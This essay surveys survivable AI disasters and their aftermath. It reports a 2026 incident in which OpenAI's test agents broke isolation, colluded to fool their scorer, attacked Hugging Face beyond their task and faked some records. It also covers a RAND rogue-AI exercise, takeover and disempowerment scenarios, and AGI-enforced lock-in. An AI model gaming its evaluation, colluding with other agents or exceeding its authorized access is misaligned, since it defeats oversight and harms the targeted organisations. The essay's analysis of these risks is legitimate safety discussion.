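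These attacks fall far short of a catastrophe. People still choose the targets and supervise the tools, and the FBI named no victims and gave no count. Officials blamed technical faults for most of the widespread outages that hit Microsoft platforms and several federal agencies in the weeks before the warning.

A successful attack on a power grid would be much worse. If 50 million people lost power and died at the same rate as Puerto Ricans did after Hurricane María, about 45,000 would die. That estimate is probably too high for an outage of a few weeks, since much of Puerto Rico went without power for months. The government would still be in charge, and engineers from elsewhere could help with repairs.

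Brian Jackson of RAND expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal consequence of using the technology. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are unavoidable in systems so complex and tightly connected that small failures combine before anyone understands them. The plausible incidents Jackson considers cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, and even the largest is well below a national or global catastrophe. He worries more that enough of these incidents could cancel out the benefits of AI.

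### A rogue AI that people manage to stop

The nearest real example so far is a break-in in July 2026 by OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of them on a set of hacking problems. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

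Many of these agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They began working together to fool the program that would score them. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group.

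The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

The attack slowed on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators could not explain. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI says agents compromised more of its own systems after that.

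The break-in fell far short of an AI takeover. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI owned, were trying to get a better test score, and controlled no weapons or power stations. RAND's researchers thought an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and the agents showed part of one, the ability to hide what they were doing. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had faked some entries, though only in small tests.

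The incident is still worrying because nobody told the agents to organize. Some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which let the group do things no single agent could. One investigator later wrote that, compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, this felt more than halfway to a full takeover.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. That report came out months before the break-in, and AI has improved quickly since. But the agents lost access to Hugging Face as soon as one company shut them out, which is consistent with the report's conclusion.

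RAND has explored how the American government might respond to a much larger attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, each with different participants playing the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, a massive cyberattack hit the United States and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set about a week later, the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible. The agents had spread through computer networks worldwide and could control robots, drones, and water and power systems.

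The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. For example, a government that blamed China might threaten retaliation, but stopping a rogue AI would require China's help. Many participants also thought it might be almost impossible to respond effectively to AI agents that had spread so widely. They wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, backup systems for essential services, and a plan written before the crisis.

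RAND's team decided in advance how far the agents had spread, so the exercise can't show whether real agents could spread that far. It does suggest that government officials would lose valuable time working out who their enemy was.

People might eventually defeat a rogue AI by shutting down data centres or even large parts of the internet, but this could itself do enormous damage. Governments might also be slow to give up their emergency powers, which could leave people less free than before.

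### A nuclear war that AI helped to start

AI could contribute to a nuclear war without seeking one. It might mistake something harmless for incoming missiles, or persuade a government that its enemy was about to attack. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who trusted the computer more might have passed the warning on.

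The leaders of the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control would help less if the people deciding relied on AI for information about what was happening and had only a few minutes to check it.

Even a war that killed 5 billion people would probably leave at least a billion survivors. The soot would clear, and no single power would be able to stop all the survivors from rebuilding. The war would probably also destroy many of the chip factories and power stations that AI depends on. Recovery could still fail for the usual reasons, such as another war or a damaged climate.

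All this assumes that AI's part in the disaster ends with the war. If a misaligned AI started the war to weaken its human opponents and kept working afterwards, the survivors would face a takeover as well as a famine.

### A takeover that spares most people

If an AI takeover spared people, they might live comfortably or in something more like a zoo, but they would have no say in which.

The best chance of reversing a takeover would come early, while the AI still depended on human workers who could go on strike. People might also find allies among AI systems that had not joined the takeover. Later, the AI could detect a rebellion long before it became dangerous.

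People who depend on the goodwill of an AI they can't remove from power are disempowered, even if it treats them well and could choose to give power back.

### A gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without any attack or rebellion. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Citizens can vote and customers can shop elsewhere, but companies also need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people influence even where they have few formal rights.

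AI could gradually remove the need of companies and governments for people's cooperation. A company might replace its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a government might replace officials because software is cheaper. Each decision may be sensible by itself. But as AI does more of the work, people lose the power to disrupt a company or government by refusing to cooperate.

Changes in one part of society could then make it harder to fix problems in others. Companies that profit from AI might use their wealth to influence elections, and AI-made news and entertainment might change what voters want. The government would depend more on taxes from those companies and less on taxes from workers.

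Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may no longer be able to meet their basic needs. If the economy grows tenfold while people's share of it falls from 100% to 20%, they have twice as much as before, though most resources now serve other purposes. If their share then falls to 5% without further growth, they have half as much as they started with. By then, they might lack the political power to demand more.

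Oil states are a rough comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, argues that governments that live on oil money have little reason to look after their citizens, and that governments that live on AI revenue would have the same problem. Saudi citizens can't vote out their rulers, but they are much richer than the paper suggests when it says that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. They are a better example of prosperity without power. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which supports the paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still need their citizens.

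People can use AI for many decisions without being disempowered in this sense. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that they may keep the right to make the final decision, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in everyday life, also distinguishes the harm AI can do to one person's judgment from the more permanent and widespread loss that Kulveit's team describes. It suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, so some people would gain influence at first while others lost it.

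*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The objection is fair, since mass unemployment could bring down governments or lead voters to restrict AI, and either might stop the process. People could also use AI to protect their own interests. But a country that restricted AI might fall behind its rivals, and an AI that faithfully served a company would not necessarily serve the company's former workers.

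### Permanent rule by a small group

Dictators have always needed the help of many people. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, they failed partly because soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a small group would need far fewer people to obey it.

Such a group might kill only the people who resisted, or nobody if it took control quietly. It would then make the important decisions, though ordinary life might change little for people who stayed out of politics. Constant surveillance would make a public revolt hard to organize, so the regime would be more likely to fall because its leaders fought one another or another country overpowered it.

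Some ways of preventing an AI takeover could make this outcome more likely. AI that always obeys its owners won't seize power for itself, but it might help them seize power. A world body that controlled all advanced computer chips could stop people from building dangerous AI, but whoever ran it would have enormous power.

### Which of these outcomes is the worst?

Someone who counts only the lives of people alive today would rank nuclear war as the worst of the six, at least if an AI takeover killed fewer than 5 billion people. They would rank a gradual loss of influence among the mildest, since it might kill nobody and make most people richer. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future could reverse that order, for the reason behind Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars.

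A simple calculation shows how much weight the future needs for the order to change. Let F be the value of humanity's whole future, measured in present lives. Suppose a nuclear war kills 5 billion people and has a 10% chance of destroying that future, while a gradual loss of influence kills nobody but has a 50% chance of being permanent. If permanent disempowerment destroys all of the future's value, the expected losses are

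nuclear war: 5 billion + 0.1F

gradual loss of influence: 0.5F

The gradual loss is worse if F is greater than 12.5 billion, about one and a half times the number of people alive now. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations will set F far higher.

The result also depends on how bad permanent disempowerment would be. If people remained healthy, rich and free in their private lives, it might destroy only a tenth of the future's value. The expected loss would then be 0.05F, and the nuclear war would be worse however much the future mattered. With these invented probabilities, disempowerment can be worse than the nuclear war only if it destroys more than a fifth of the future's value.

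People can therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about which danger to work on first. A permanent dictatorship is easier to judge than a future in which people are prosperous but disempowered, because the dictatorship might oppress every generation that lived under it.

### Could anyone make lock-in last?

No government has lasted forever, which is good reason to doubt that any future one could. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century but less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of falling of no more than about 1 in 1.4 million.

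Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make such tiny risks possible. Their main claim is that an AGI-run institution could preserve a set of goals and pursue them competently for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. The institution would need to start with enough military and economic power to defend itself against everyone else.

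Past regimes changed partly because rulers died and their successors wanted different things. AI doesn't have to age, and its owners can copy it exactly. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how people might use this to enforce a constitution:

1. They train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. They give it the power to do so.
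3. They store copies in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, they use an original copy to check that the goals have stayed the same.

It would be as if Americans could ask James Madison what he had meant by a clause and had to accept his answer.

Copies can also correct one another's errors. Suppose the institution keeps five copies of its rules, each with a 1% chance of being damaged between one check and the next. At each check, it restores all five to the version most of them share. Damage can survive a check only if it affects at least three copies, which has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. More copies and more frequent checks would make the risk far smaller.

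Forethought adds that rulers might extend their own lives, design successors who shared their values, or change their own minds so that they could never have doubts. Inventions have often upset regimes, but there might eventually be little left to invent. If people settled other star systems and could easily defend them, whoever claimed them first might keep them indefinitely.

These arguments show only that lock-in may be possible, not that it is likely. The most obvious obstacle is that several countries or companies might develop AGI at about the same time, with none strong enough to overrule the others. A reader of Forethought's article suggested that competition among immortal rulers with different values could then work like natural selection, leaving the future as open as the course of evolution.

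Perfect copying preserves mistakes as well as good rules. The five copies protect the institution only if they fail independently, just as scattering survivors protects them only from disasters that don't strike every group at once. If the original AGI misunderstood its instructions, every copy would misunderstand them in the same way. The founders would also have to give the AGI exactly the goals they intended, which nobody can yet do reliably.

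Revolt is most likely while the regime still depends on people. Engineers could sabotage the system, and the regime's founders could quarrel over what the AGI should enforce. A ruling group that got through this period without splitting would be much harder to remove.

Rivalry and error might end a dictatorship without giving power back to ordinary people. One AI-run regime could replace another many times, just as conquered peoples have often had new rulers without becoming free. Competition is also one of the main causes of gradual disempowerment, so more of it wouldn't necessarily help. A permanent loss of human influence therefore seems much more likely than lock-in of one particular set of values, since it doesn't require anyone to keep the world the same.

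### Would a survivable disaster serve as a warning?

Near-disasters have sometimes led governments to act. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. A frightening but limited AI disaster might similarly persuade people to accept rules they would otherwise reject.

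The Hugging Face break-in did produce some responses like this. OpenAI let outside investigators examine about 1,300 records of what its agents had done, and invited them back twice when they needed more data. The Decoder reports that METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. Two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, one of them, Ted Lieu, cited the break-in as an example of the problem the bill was meant to address.

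*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes one person's reaction. Its author had expected politicians and the public to come down hard on AI companies once the danger became real, and thought the break-in might be "the jolt society needs", but saw that society was mostly not waking up.

There are several reasons to expect the warning to fail. There was already a sign of trouble before the July attack, when OpenAI's agents began using unauthorized message boards during training in May. Either nobody noticed the message boards, or noticing them did not prevent the attack.

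People can also learn the wrong lesson. The first reports said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, and outsiders took a month to establish that this was mostly wrong. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to read the records and had to rely on AI agents that often made mistakes. If a break-in looks like an ordinary cyberattack, governments may respond with better passwords and network security, which are useful but don't address why the agents attacked. In RAND's exercise, the incident could have served as a warning, but a mistaken belief about who was responsible could have led to war.

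The warnings people receive will also come disproportionately from AI that is bad at hiding what it does. The agents in July were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the investigators found no sign that they were trying to deceive humans. More capable agents that were trying to deceive people might leave no evidence of what they did. If companies fix only the behavior they can see, they could see fewer incidents even as the danger grows.

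People who understand a warning may still have strong reasons not to act on it. Axios notes that investors press AI companies to build quickly and that Chinese competitors are also developing powerful models. Political responses can also fall short, because a bill may never become law and a voluntary investigation is weaker than a compulsory one.

A disaster would probably make people act, but the response in 2026 gives little reason to rely on them doing enough. Their response would be most useful if governments had already agreed on what to investigate and which systems to shut down. A gradual loss of influence might never prompt a response, because no single day would be bad enough to alarm anyone.
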